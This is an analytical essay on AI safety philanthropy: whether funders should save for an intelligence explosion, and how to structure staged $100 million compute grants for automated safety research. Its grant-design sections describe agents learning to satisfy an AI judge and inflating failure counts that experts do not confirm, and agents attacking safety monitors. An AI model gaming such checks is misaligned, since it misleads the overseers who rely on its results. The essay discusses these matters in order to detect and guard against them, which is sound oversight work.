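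He and Davidson also discuss reasons the argument might fail. New donors could fund the best projects first. A richer world might offer fewer good opportunities. A donor's values might change while saving for a long time, although the donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. Spending too much too quickly, whether early or late, could also attract grifters or distort the field. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, perhaps because they can give everything away without running out of good projects.

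According to Forethought, MacAskill's most serious worry is that a funder may have to learn through a sequence of real-world trials that no amount of AI labor can speed up. Suppose a foundation needs four rounds of grants to find out what works, and each round takes six months. If the foundation starts at the beginning of an intelligence explosion that lasts one year, it will complete only two rounds before the explosion ends.

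Ajeya Cotra described a similar limit on research in her interview with 80,000 Hours. A deep theoretical problem may require several insights, each of which depends on the one before. A hundred agents can look for the first insight in parallel, but none of them can start on the second until one of them finds the first.

### How fast invested money might grow

Money that grows by 100 percent a year increases tenfold in a little over three years. At 50 percent a year, that takes almost six years, and at 5 percent, about 47. So the case for waiting depends on returns far above those of an ordinary share portfolio.

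Readers argued about this in the comments on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026). One thought it was reasonable to expect returns of 50 to 100 percent a year, based on the record of investment funds that bet on AI. He added that AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up perhaps 3 percent of the world's capital today. If they grow to be most of it over the next decade, an investor who owns those industries could make about 30 times the original stake. That is only about 41 percent a year, less than the range he was defending.

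Dickens usually assumes a return of 5 percent after inflation. He replied that a few excellent years are no reason to expect more, since other investors will already have bid up the price in response. Shares that do especially well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. Anyone who expects AI shares to keep outperforming needs a specific reason to think the market is wrong.

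MacAskill and Davidson do have such a reason, the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but a funder has to be confident both that it is coming and that investors are underestimating it. The bet has the advantage that it would pay best when a funder most needs to buy AI labor. If AI progress disappoints, the shares may fall, but there will be more time to do the research.

### When everyone else is richer too

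In August, Carol N (2026) replied to the draft in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written on behalf of Manifund, a platform through which donors fund charitable projects. The reply suggests that a large donor should give 30 to 50 percent of its budget before the end of 2029, six to ten times the share proposed in the draft, mainly because later donations will have far more competition. Many future donors already hold their wealth in Anthropic or OpenAI, so their money will grow along with that of a donor who waits.

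If a donor gives $1 billion in a year when all other donors together give $1 billion, the gift is half of the total. If the donor instead waits until the money has grown tenfold, the gift will be $10 billion. But Carol N assumes that other donors still have $100 billion a year to give, also invested in AI. That money will have grown tenfold too, to $1 trillion a year, so the $10 billion gift will be only 1 percent of the total. If a donor's impact is proportional to its share of all giving, the gift does fifty times as much good now as later.

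The assumed pool is probably too large. The estimate from early 2026 was $100 billion in total, not per year. If that total grew tenfold and donors spent it over ten years, they would give $100 billion a year. The waiting donor would then provide 9 percent of all giving, and giving now would be 5.5 times as good as waiting. The pool for AI safety could be even smaller if many of the new donors, like the OpenAI Foundation, prefer other causes.

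The result depends even more on how quickly extra money loses its value:

| How good results depend on total yearly giving | Other donors later give $100 billion a year | Other donors later give $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Impact equals the donor's share of giving | Giving now is 5.5 times as good | Giving now is 50 times as good |
| Results grow with the square root of giving | Waiting is 1.2 times as good | Giving now is 2.6 times as good |
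| Every dollar does the same amount of good | Waiting is 10 times as good | Waiting is 10 times as good |

The first row fits the earlier estimate that the value of a further dollar halves when yearly spending doubles. That estimate was about nonprofits, which have to find people to hire. The value of a further dollar might fall more slowly for AI labor, because a funder can buy another million agent-hours without recruiting anyone. But more labor on the same problem can suddenly stop helping. In Anthropic's largest experiment with automated safety research, none of the last 112 attempts improved on the best earlier one.

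### What late money may be unable to buy

Another objection to waiting is that people may have little influence left by the time the money is ready. MacAskill suggests that donors could eventually let an aligned AI run a foundation. Manifund thinks that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds much like letting AI take over. Manifund would prefer to spend while people still have some power and can practise using AI well.

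The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, calling the case for waiting "bonkers" in a passage that a reader quoted under Carol N's post. He argues that by the time the investments have paid off, either people will have lost control or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. In both cases, the best chance to change the outcome will have passed. He adds that investing in AI may speed up the problem the donor wants to solve.

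In the same discussion, Carol N traced part of this disagreement to different views of the future. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. A donor who mainly wants to improve those futures has more reason to save, because how to do that may be clearer once the explosion has begun. Mowshowitz is more concerned with whether humanity survives. AI safety research mainly aims to prevent a catastrophe, so its funders have a stronger reason to spend before the danger arrives.

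People and organisations also take years to develop. A new group has to decide what to work on, build trust among its staff and earn a reputation outside. Funders learn which grants work by making some and reviewing the results. Elections also have fixed dates. Manifund pointed out that people would spend $20 billion on the 2026 American election, and money that donors saved past November can no longer affect it.

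Foundations can also be slow. Applicants often wait three to six months for a decision, which could be half of a one-year intelligence explosion. Cotra said that at Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually finds a grant and then has to convince a manager, and information passes up through as many as four layers of staff. Nobody would want to approve a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor that way, but she did not know what a better process would look like. Her interviewer thought he would hesitate for a long time in that position, for fear of spending $10 billion too early and achieving nothing.

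Automation might solve this problem by giving the foundation many more workers. Cotra imagined its AI team growing from 45 people to the equivalent of 1,000. She was more worried that agents would become excellent at mathematics or technical safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking. The foundation's staff would then have little experience of how useful agents had become, and could miss the right moment to buy AI labor.

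She advises spending the years before crunch time on whatever takes a long time to set up, such as physical infrastructure or public agreement on a new idea. One example is a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI progress, because such an idea takes years to become familiar enough for leaders to consider.

### Spreading money over an uncertain period

A donor who doesn't know when spending will stop mattering can divide the money between several possible dates. Dickens built a simple model for his own donations that assumes his money will be useless after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. Early gifts can have effects that compound, while later ones benefit from better information.

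Suppose the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away. He would spend half of the money at 20 percent a year and the other half at 10 percent, so he would give 15 percent of his starting wealth in each of the first five years, then 5 percent a year for as long as the money is still useful. With a median date seven years away and a realistic spread around it, he would give about 20 percent in the first year and less in each later year. That first gift is four times the share that MacAskill's draft reportedly suggests for the whole period to the end of 2029.

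The model leaves out investment returns, which are the main reason to wait. An older model includes them and also assumes that money left over after human-level AI arrives can still do good. If the median arrival date is ten years away, its recommended spending is only 5 percent a year in the first decade. In an earlier draft of that model, leftover money had no value, and the recommended spending was much higher. A funder who accepts the low figure should therefore be fairly sure that the money will still be useful after human-level AI arrives.

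### Protecting a budget from rising prices

A funder who waits also risks compute becoming too expensive. Rents for H100 chips on one-year contracts rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, so a fixed cash budget bought 28 percent fewer chip-hours by the end of that period.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra proposed keeping part of a foundation's portfolio in investments that gain value when compute becomes more expensive. The simplest are shares in Nvidia and other public companies that profit from AI. If demand for chips drives up both compute rents and share prices, the gain on the shares helps pay the higher rents. If both fall, the foundation loses money on its shares but needs less money for the same work. The protection is imperfect because rents can also rise while share prices fall, for example if chip factories had to close and chipmakers had less to sell.

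The more extreme version is for the foundation to own chips, renting them to commercial customers until crunch time begins and then using them for its own AI labor. Owning them protects the foundation against a shortage as well as a high price. But chips become outdated, and somebody has to house and run them. The foundation would also have to stop renting them out just when the rent was highest. Until then, its customers might use the chips to speed up capability research.

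Neither investment gives the foundation a model to run, and Cotra acknowledges that it may need deals with the laboratories to run their latest models on its chips. A laboratory would have to let its secret weights run on someone else's hardware, or install the foundation's chips in its own data centre. Without a deal, the foundation could use open-weight models, but these are about four months behind the latest models, and that gap could matter far more during an intelligence explosion than it does now. If ability doubled every month, a model four months behind would be one sixteenth as capable.

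Shares in the laboratories would protect a funder if the laboratories made large profits by raising their prices. They would not help if a laboratory stopped selling its best model, which is the risk outside groups face during crunch time. A contract signed while the laboratories are still competing for customers might protect a funder better than any investment, provided that the laboratory honors it under pressure.

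### A break-even calculation

The main considerations fit into one formula. A dollar that a funder saves for later AI labor is worth V times as much as a dollar spent on AI labor today, where

V = (1 − p) · R · G / (G · M)^e

Here p is the chance that money spent later comes too late to matter. R is how many times larger the invested money becomes, G is how many times more AI labor a dollar buys, and M is how many times larger other donors' yearly spending becomes. The exponent e measures how quickly extra research loses its value. It loses none if e is 0, while if e is 1, the value of the next piece of research halves whenever the total doubles. Waiting is better if V is above 1.

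G appears twice because other donors also benefit from cheaper AI labor. The saved dollar buys more research, but so do other donors' dollars, which makes each piece of research worth less. If e is 1, the two effects cancel, and the funder gains nothing from the fall in price. In that case, the formula closely matches the rule that a donor's impact equals their share of all giving.

Suppose the funder would wait three years. The assumptions in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. They give R = 1.5³ = 3.375, G = 2³ = 8 and M = 10, so with e = 0.5

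V = 0.6 × 3.375 × 8 / √80 ≈ 1.8

A saved dollar is then worth 1.8 times as much as one spent today. The table's last column shows how far each assumption can change, with the others held constant, before spending now becomes better than saving.

| | Assumption | Spending now is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Investment return | 50 percent a year | It is below 23 percent a year |
| Price of AI labor | Halves every year | It falls by less than 26 percent a year |
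| Other donors' yearly spending | Grows tenfold | It grows more than 33-fold |
| Chance that late spending comes too late | 40 percent | It is above 67 percent |
| Loss of value when total research doubles | 29 percent (e = 0.5) | It is above 36 percent (e = 0.64) |

The quantity in the last row has the smallest margin, and nobody has measured it for AI labor. If the value of extra research halves with each doubling, V drops to 0.2, and a dollar does five times as much good now as later. If extra research never loses value, V is 16. Dickens's return of 5 percent a year would by itself reduce V to about 0.6.

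The price of AI labor is an especially unreliable guide to the cost of research, because research also needs experiment compute and chip rents have been rising. In Anthropic's searches on small models, chips accounted for about 53 percent of the cost. If agents become eight times cheaper over three years and chip prices stay the same, a dollar buys only 1.7 times as much of that research, and V falls from 1.8 to 0.83. For the runs on larger models, where chips accounted for 92 percent of the cost, V falls to 0.66. On these assumptions, waiting makes sense for work that consists almost entirely of inference, such as reading transcripts, but not for training experiments. Better agents could change this by choosing experiments more carefully and wasting fewer of them.

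A very large donor can't treat other people's spending as given, because its own decision affects how much money is available now and later. If every large donor waits, projects today are underfunded and even more money is available later, which makes giving now more attractive. If they all give now, waiting becomes more attractive. The largest donors should therefore spread their spending over time even when the formula favors one date.

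The formula also ignores that later work builds on early work. With the original assumptions, spending now would be as good as waiting if its results became 22 percent more valuable each year because other researchers built on them. The results of most spending on agents probably won't gain value that fast, but those of spending on training people might, since somebody will have to direct the agents that funders buy later. A funder who wanted to spend $1.5 billion a year on agents would need 10,000 researchers if each used as much inference as OpenAI's median researcher did in August 2026, or more than 850 if each used as much as OpenAI's heaviest users. Agents may need much less direction by then, as MacAskill and Davidson expect. If they don't, a funder who saved everything for AI labor would have too few people to use it well.

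## How to design a grant that pays mostly for compute

A funder who wants to buy AI labor before anyone knows how well it works can start with a small payment and make each larger one depend on results. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposed such a grant in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, which he posted on LessWrong on 3 April 2026 as his personal opinion. He thinks funders have been far too cautious and should spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years. Some of that could go to better salaries and faster hiring, but he considers automated research the obvious way to spend more quickly.

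### Three grants in sequence

In Hobbhahn's example, a group submits a sketch of an automated research procedure that it expects to keep producing useful results as spending rises. The funder gives the group $5 million for one year. If the group meets a condition that both sides agreed on in advance, the funder quickly adds $14 million. It adds another $108 million if the group reaches a second milestone. The last two grants could be only a few months apart.

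| Stage | Total | Compute | Salaries and other costs | Compute share | Compute per staff hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | 60% | $225 |
| 2 | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | 71% | $375 |
| 3 | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | 93% | $1,875 |

The last column assumes that all the money not spent on compute pays for staff at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers. The staff budget doubles at each stage, while the compute budget more than triples in the second stage and grows tenfold in the third. In the third stage, each person would direct about twice as much compute per hour as OpenAI's heavy users (90th percentile) spent on inference in August 2026.

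The same people would also have to check the results. Anthropic's runs on a 72-billion-parameter model would cost $460 per attempt at list prices, so $100 million would buy about 217,000 attempts. Spending ten minutes on each would take two thirds of the staff's time. At the small-model price of $14, the same money would buy about 7 million attempts, and at that pace the staff could read only one in 22 even if they did nothing else. The third stage therefore makes sense only for research that programs can mostly check.

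Hobbhahn's favourite candidate is monitoring, which fits that description well. Agents can insert artificial failures into real records of AI systems at work, or create realistic failures in test environments, and he thinks either method could produce millions of good examples. One set of agents can then attack the monitor while another improves it. Apollo has seen early positive results from this work and is building a product around it, so Hobbhahn has a professional interest in such grants.

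He also suggests automated auditing, with or without access to a model's internals, and evaluations of what models tend to do. Agents would create the evaluations by combining a library of realistic situations with a list of feared failures. A thousand situations and 200 failures would give 200,000 possible tests. Conceptual alignment research would be the most valuable work to automate, but he is much less sure how to do it and expects many such grants to fail early. He finds current models surprisingly bad at it, and says they seem to give some answer instead of trying to give a good one.

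### Reading a plot of money against safety

By default, Hobbhahn would base further funding on a plot of a safety measure against money spent. To qualify for the third grant, a group might have to add four points that show little or no diminishing returns. The funder and the group must also both be convinced that the improvement does not come from gaming the metric.

Suppose three groups each have agents that search a model for serious failures, such as situations in which it deceives its user. An AI judge counts the distinct failures that the agents report, and human experts then check them. These numbers are invented:

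| Compute spent so far | Group A, confirmed by experts | Group B, confirmed by experts | Group C, counted by the AI judge | Group C, confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $375,000 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| $750,000 | 37 | 34 | 46 | 31 |
| $1.5 million | 69 | 43 | 95 | 35 |
| $3 million | 128 | 47 | 190 | 36 |

Group A should get the next grant. Each time its spending doubles, the number of failures it has found and confirmed rises by about 85 percent. The first 20 cost $18,750 each, and the last 59 cost about $25,400 each. If the pattern continues, the group would find about 340 more with the second grant's $10 million, at $29,000 each, and about 2,700 more with the third grant's $100 million, at $37,000 each. The funder can then ask whether finding another serious failure is worth $37,000.

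Group B is finding fewer failures per dollar. With its most recent $1.5 million, it found four, at $375,000 each. The method may be unable to find the failures that remain, or the model may have few left. To find out which, the funder could have someone train ten known failures into a copy of the model and see how many the agents find. If they find nine, the method works well and the model probably has few failures left, so the group needs a new model to examine more than it needs $10 million.

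When group C's spending rose from $1.5 million to $3 million, the AI judge counted 95 more failures, but experts confirmed only one more. The agents have learned what the judge accepts. A funder who looked only at the judge's count, which roughly doubles at every step, would rank group C's plot as the best. If a careful check takes six hours, checking all 190 reports would cost $171,000. A random sample of 50 would cost $45,000 and would easily distinguish group C's final confirmation rate of 19 percent from its initial 91 percent.

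The choice of axes matters too, and Hobbhahn doesn't specify it. Suppose a fourth group finds 20, 40, 60 and 80 failures at the same four levels of spending. If each step along the horizontal axis is a doubling of spending, these points form a straight line, and an optimistic funder might miss that every further 20 failures cost twice as much as the last. The next $10 million would find about 42 failures at $236,000 each, and the $100 million after that would find about 62 at $1.6 million each. A funder can avoid this mistake by agreeing in advance on the highest acceptable cost per additional result.

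If a group switches to a better or cheaper model partway through the grant, its later points improve for reasons unrelated to the amount spent, and the plot makes spending look more effective than it is. Rerunning one of the early points with the new model would show how much of the gain came from the switch. Repeating each point several times would also help, because four points from single runs could form a convincing line by luck.

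### Who should hold the tests

Hobbhahn concedes that groups may game every measure. He would look for more robust measures and, if gaming persisted, treat it as evidence that the funder should end that programme. This is reasonable for the first stage, where a failure costs at most $5 million. It is less reassuring for the third, because a measure that works at $3 million can fail at $100 million, when agents have had far more attempts to score well on it.

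The people have a reason to game the measure too. A group with a good plot gets a grant almost eight times as large as its last one, so it would be a mistake to let that group choose the tests, run them and report the results. A funder could pay a separate team to keep a set of hidden tests and replace them at each stage. Five percent of the third grant is $5.4 million, which would pay for 36,000 hours of building tests and checking results at $150 an hour.

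Anthropic's August study used separate benchmarks for the agents to improve on, for hidden checks and for general capability. A funder could ask grantees to do the same and plot the scores for each as a separate line. If scores rise on the benchmarks the agents are trying to improve but not on the hidden checks, the group is probably gaming the measure. If general capability scores fall, the method is damaging the model.

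A good measure also has to be relevant to safety. Hobbhahn's example is the number of distinct "egregiously misaligned" features that interpretability agents find in a model, provided a human expert agrees that they are serious and varied. One reader pointed out that a well-behaved model may contain such features too, because it has to recognise terrible behaviour. The count could then rise without showing that anything is wrong with the model. Protection against gaming would not fix this problem, and the funder would have to discover it before the first grant.

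### A large sum and few people to approve it

The same reader argued that because $100 million is a significant part of all the money available for reducing extreme risks from AI, success on the measure should mean solving a significant part of the whole problem. The three grants total $127 million, about an eighth of what AI safety nonprofits were spending in a year. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, so the third grant alone would have been up to 70 percent of that total.

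One reply was that funders have enough money to pay for such grants without cutting anything else. A commenter in the later discussion of *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* agreed that funders have the money, but not that the grants would take nothing from other work. Coefficient Giving says it lacks people to decide on grants, so its staff can't spend time on automation without taking it from other fields. Hiring more staff would not remove the choice, because each new person could also work on either.

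Such people are hard to hire. A reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said they had been told that the job needs someone relatively senior who focuses on AI safety, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. The organisation hiring had just extended its deadline because too few people had applied.

But the shortage could also favor large compute grants. One decision about $108 million replaces at least 21 decisions about grants of $5 million or less, and far more at typical sizes. Even if the large grant takes ten times as much work to assess as a smaller one, a grantmaker still distributes more money per hour of work. A single mistake could waste much more money, though. Giving the money in stages reduces that risk, because most failures happen before the expensive stage. If ten groups received the first grant, three the second and one the third, the programme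 would cost $200 million, of which $73 million would go to the nine groups that stopped early.

Another commenter asked what an outside group could offer that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI could not, since those laboratories already have better models, more chips and more expertise. Part of the answer may be that Hobbhahn would require the recipient to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the procedure, for example by releasing the code, while a laboratory can keep a useful method to itself. He also suggests that after the third grant the group could help laboratories adopt the method, or even join one of them. The argument for paying an outside group is therefore strongest for methods that many companies could use and that researchers can test on public models.

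### Separate groups or shared resources

Another objection, from one reader, is that each group would try to raise its own safety score without learning from the others. This reader favors an open ecosystem over bigger grants, and thinks teams the size of METR, Apollo or Redwood Research would get further by collaborating openly with academics, companies and independent researchers than by each dealing separately with a central funder.

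Others would go further and give researchers resources instead of grants. *What research commons can learn from UBI*, which borrows its argument from universal basic income, claims that serious safety researchers lack specific resources more than they lack money, such as time on the right chips, properly licensed data, and models too expensive for one group to train. It describes a pool of these resources that a defined research community could use without submitting proposals. *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* argues that even a thousand times as many grantmakers could not spend a large amount of new money well, because the field lacks the people and ideas to use it.

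Any number of groups can use the same agent software, training data or recorded attacks, but a group that uses a chip keeps others from using it. If 500 researchers shared $100 million of compute equally, each would get $200,000. That would pay for 97 of Anthropic's small-model searches but only one of its week-long runs on a larger model at list prices. Hobbhahn wants to test spending $100 million on one promising procedure, but the pool could not do that without some review.

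A funder could combine the two by sharing software, data and open benchmarks, and awarding chips competitively. Hidden tests would have to stay out of the shared pool. The funder could also require groups to publish after every stage. Hobbhahn describes publication as part of the step after the third grant, but most groups would never get that far, and other groups could learn from their failures. Earlier publication would also answer much of the objection about isolated groups.

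### When safety methods help capability research

Some of these procedures could also speed up research on making models more powerful. Hobbhahn takes this most seriously for conceptual research, where training agents on fuzzy safety questions may also make them better at fuzzy capability questions. He is unsure how much more safety would benefit. He argues for trying anyway because most companies' plans for aligning superintelligence already rely on automated research, so somebody will have to do this work eventually. He also expects some gains to be specific to safety, just as cybersecurity training still helps a model that has already improved through general coding practice.

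The first reason is weak support for a grant. If companies will do the work anyway, a funder needs to explain what $100 million adds, such as earlier results or results that everyone can use. The second reason is more convincing, and a group can test it by running the same procedure twice, once with a safety score and once with an ordinary product score. If the agents improve just as much on the product score, the method is a general research tool, and publishing it helps capability researchers too.

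Hobbhahn wants recipients in this area to be more careful about what they publish and willing to shut down a project if it helps capabilities more than alignment. That conflicts with his rule that every successful group must publish. Caution also matters for auditing, where he warns that the test scenarios resemble the environments companies use for training, so a developer could train a model on them directly. The grant agreement should therefore specify who can withhold a result and for what reasons. If only the recipient decides, a for-profit company could use safety as an excuse to keep a valuable method private.

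### What a funder can do before the grants get large

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra said that the most important preparation is to track how useful AI is for the work a foundation pays for. She would encourage grantees to automate their own work and repeatedly test how much of it agents can do. If agents were very good at mathematics, for example, the foundation might fund more mathematical safety research. She would also assign someone to watch for such changes.

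A foundation could test agents with shadow evaluations like those Kirgis and colleagues ran. Grantees would grade the agents' work on questions from their own unpublished projects. At the same $3,000 in API credits per test, testing with 20 grantees twice a year would take up to $120,000 in credits, plus the cost of chips. Grading would add $144,000 if each test took three working days to grade at $150 an hour. Africa suggests, with low confidence, also testing models on theoretical computer science, modelling risks, making vague concerns precise, and proposing and rating research directions. With regular tests, a funder could see when it becomes worth paying for agents to do a task they used to fail.

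Cotra's second suggestion is to account for AI labor separately from other grants, so that staff know what share of giving goes to it and whether that share is growing fast enough. Suppose a foundation spends 2 percent of its money on AI labor today and wants to spend 50 percent in six years. If the share grows steadily, it must grow by about 71 percent a year and reach 10 percent after three years. If it is still 3 percent by then, the foundation will have to either raise it very abruptly or change the target.

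The accounts should also list spending on the agents separately from spending on the chips that run their experiments. Letting the group move money between the two would be safer than giving it a fixed allowance of API credits. The funder could release the money in monthly installments, since the agents in the shadow evaluations spent their credits either too slowly or too fast.

Cotra had no answer for how a foundation should approve a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor, but Hobbhahn's stages suggest one. Senior staff could approve all the stages at the start, including the tests and the required results, and junior staff would then only have to confirm that the group had met the conditions. The second and third payments could follow within days, though the funder should keep the right to stop if the tests are found to be flawed.

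Faster decisions leave less time to scrutinize each grant. After the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed in 2022, leaving many researchers without promised grants, Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks and could not look closely at any of them. Later she spent much more effort on a narrow call for benchmarks that test AI agents. The call described the properties of a good benchmark and gave examples of good and bad ones. It led to $25 million in grants, including one for Cybench, a widely used test of hacking ability. Cotra acknowledges that with less effort per grant she might have funded twice as much across ten areas.

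That call is also a precedent for paying people to build tests, which may be the best use of money while good measures are scarce. A companion call for evidence other than benchmarks, such as surveys and randomised trials, attracted much less interest and led to only $2 million to $3 million in grants. Cotra thinks this is because good measurements of this kind are harder to devise. A funder who needs them may therefore have to find people who could build them and suggest projects, instead of waiting for applications.

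A prize is another way to pay for tests. The SafeBench competition gave $250,000 to eight new safety benchmarks out of nearly a hundred entries, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Prizes save grantmakers' time because anyone can enter and the judges see finished work. But entrants have to pay for the work themselves first, and the average prize of about $31,000 covers only about 200 hours at $150 an hour. Prizes of that size suit benchmarks that people can build cheaply or were planning to build anyway.

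Africa advises funders to stop paying people mainly to carry out well-specified experiments, and to pay instead for tools, open-ended technical work and researchers who can make vague concerns precise. Africa and Hobbhahn would both spend less on human programmers, but Africa would spend the savings on people with good judgment and Hobbhahn would spend them on compute. A group needs Africa's version if its agents sit idle for lack of good questions, and Hobbhahn's if it has reliable tests and a list of methods it can't afford to try.

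### What funders pay for now

Among the larger programmes, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) came closest to Hobbhahn's first stage. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if it received enough good applications. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Researchers could ask for money solely to use frontier models, rent cloud computing or buy human data, and the foundation expected to decide faster on some of these requests.

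Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect an answer within two weeks. The foundation then invited some of them to send a full proposal, and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving it. This is quick for a new grant, but slow for a group that has just met its milestone and has agents ready to run. The call closed to ordinary applications in April 2025. Hobbhahn's $5 million grant would have been at the top of the call's range, and his second grant is almost three times as large.

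The call's priorities also suited automation fairly well. It covered 21 research areas and prioritised, among others, tests of control measures, searches for inputs that make models misbehave, and attempts to break existing alignment methods. It set a higher bar for conceptual work and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, where compute alone would not have helped much.

The AI Safety Fund is much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set it up in 2023 with just over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one round split over $5 million among 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, for an average of roughly $460,000 each. One grant went to Apollo for monitors that detect scheming, which is close to the work Hobbhahn wants to scale up. The remaining money is for narrow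 projects on urgent bottlenecks, so the fund could pay for a hidden test set or a small trial of an automated procedure, but not for running the procedure at scale.

Governments also fund some of this research. The UK AI Security Institute, where Africa works, supports outside researchers through its Alignment Project. His advice to favor open-ended work, precise questions and tools was partly about what his own team should fund.

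The field's large grants have mostly gone to organisations, not to compute. In a 2025 talk, Manifund's founder listed $60 million from Open Philanthropy to MATS, a research training programme, and $25 million each to FAR.AI and BlueDot, all over two to three years. He complained that grants are slow and restrictive, that funders budget by what the work costs instead of what it is worth, and that they play "funder chicken", each waiting for another to pay first.

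Budgeting by cost is a particular problem for compute. A group that makes its agents twice as efficient needs half as much money for the same results, so it may get a smaller grant. Under Hobbhahn's plan, the same improvement would make the group's plot steeper and help it qualify for a larger grant. He thinks funders have to announce such a programme publicly, because people capable of running a $100 million project have other good options and won't plan one unless they know they could get a grant for it.
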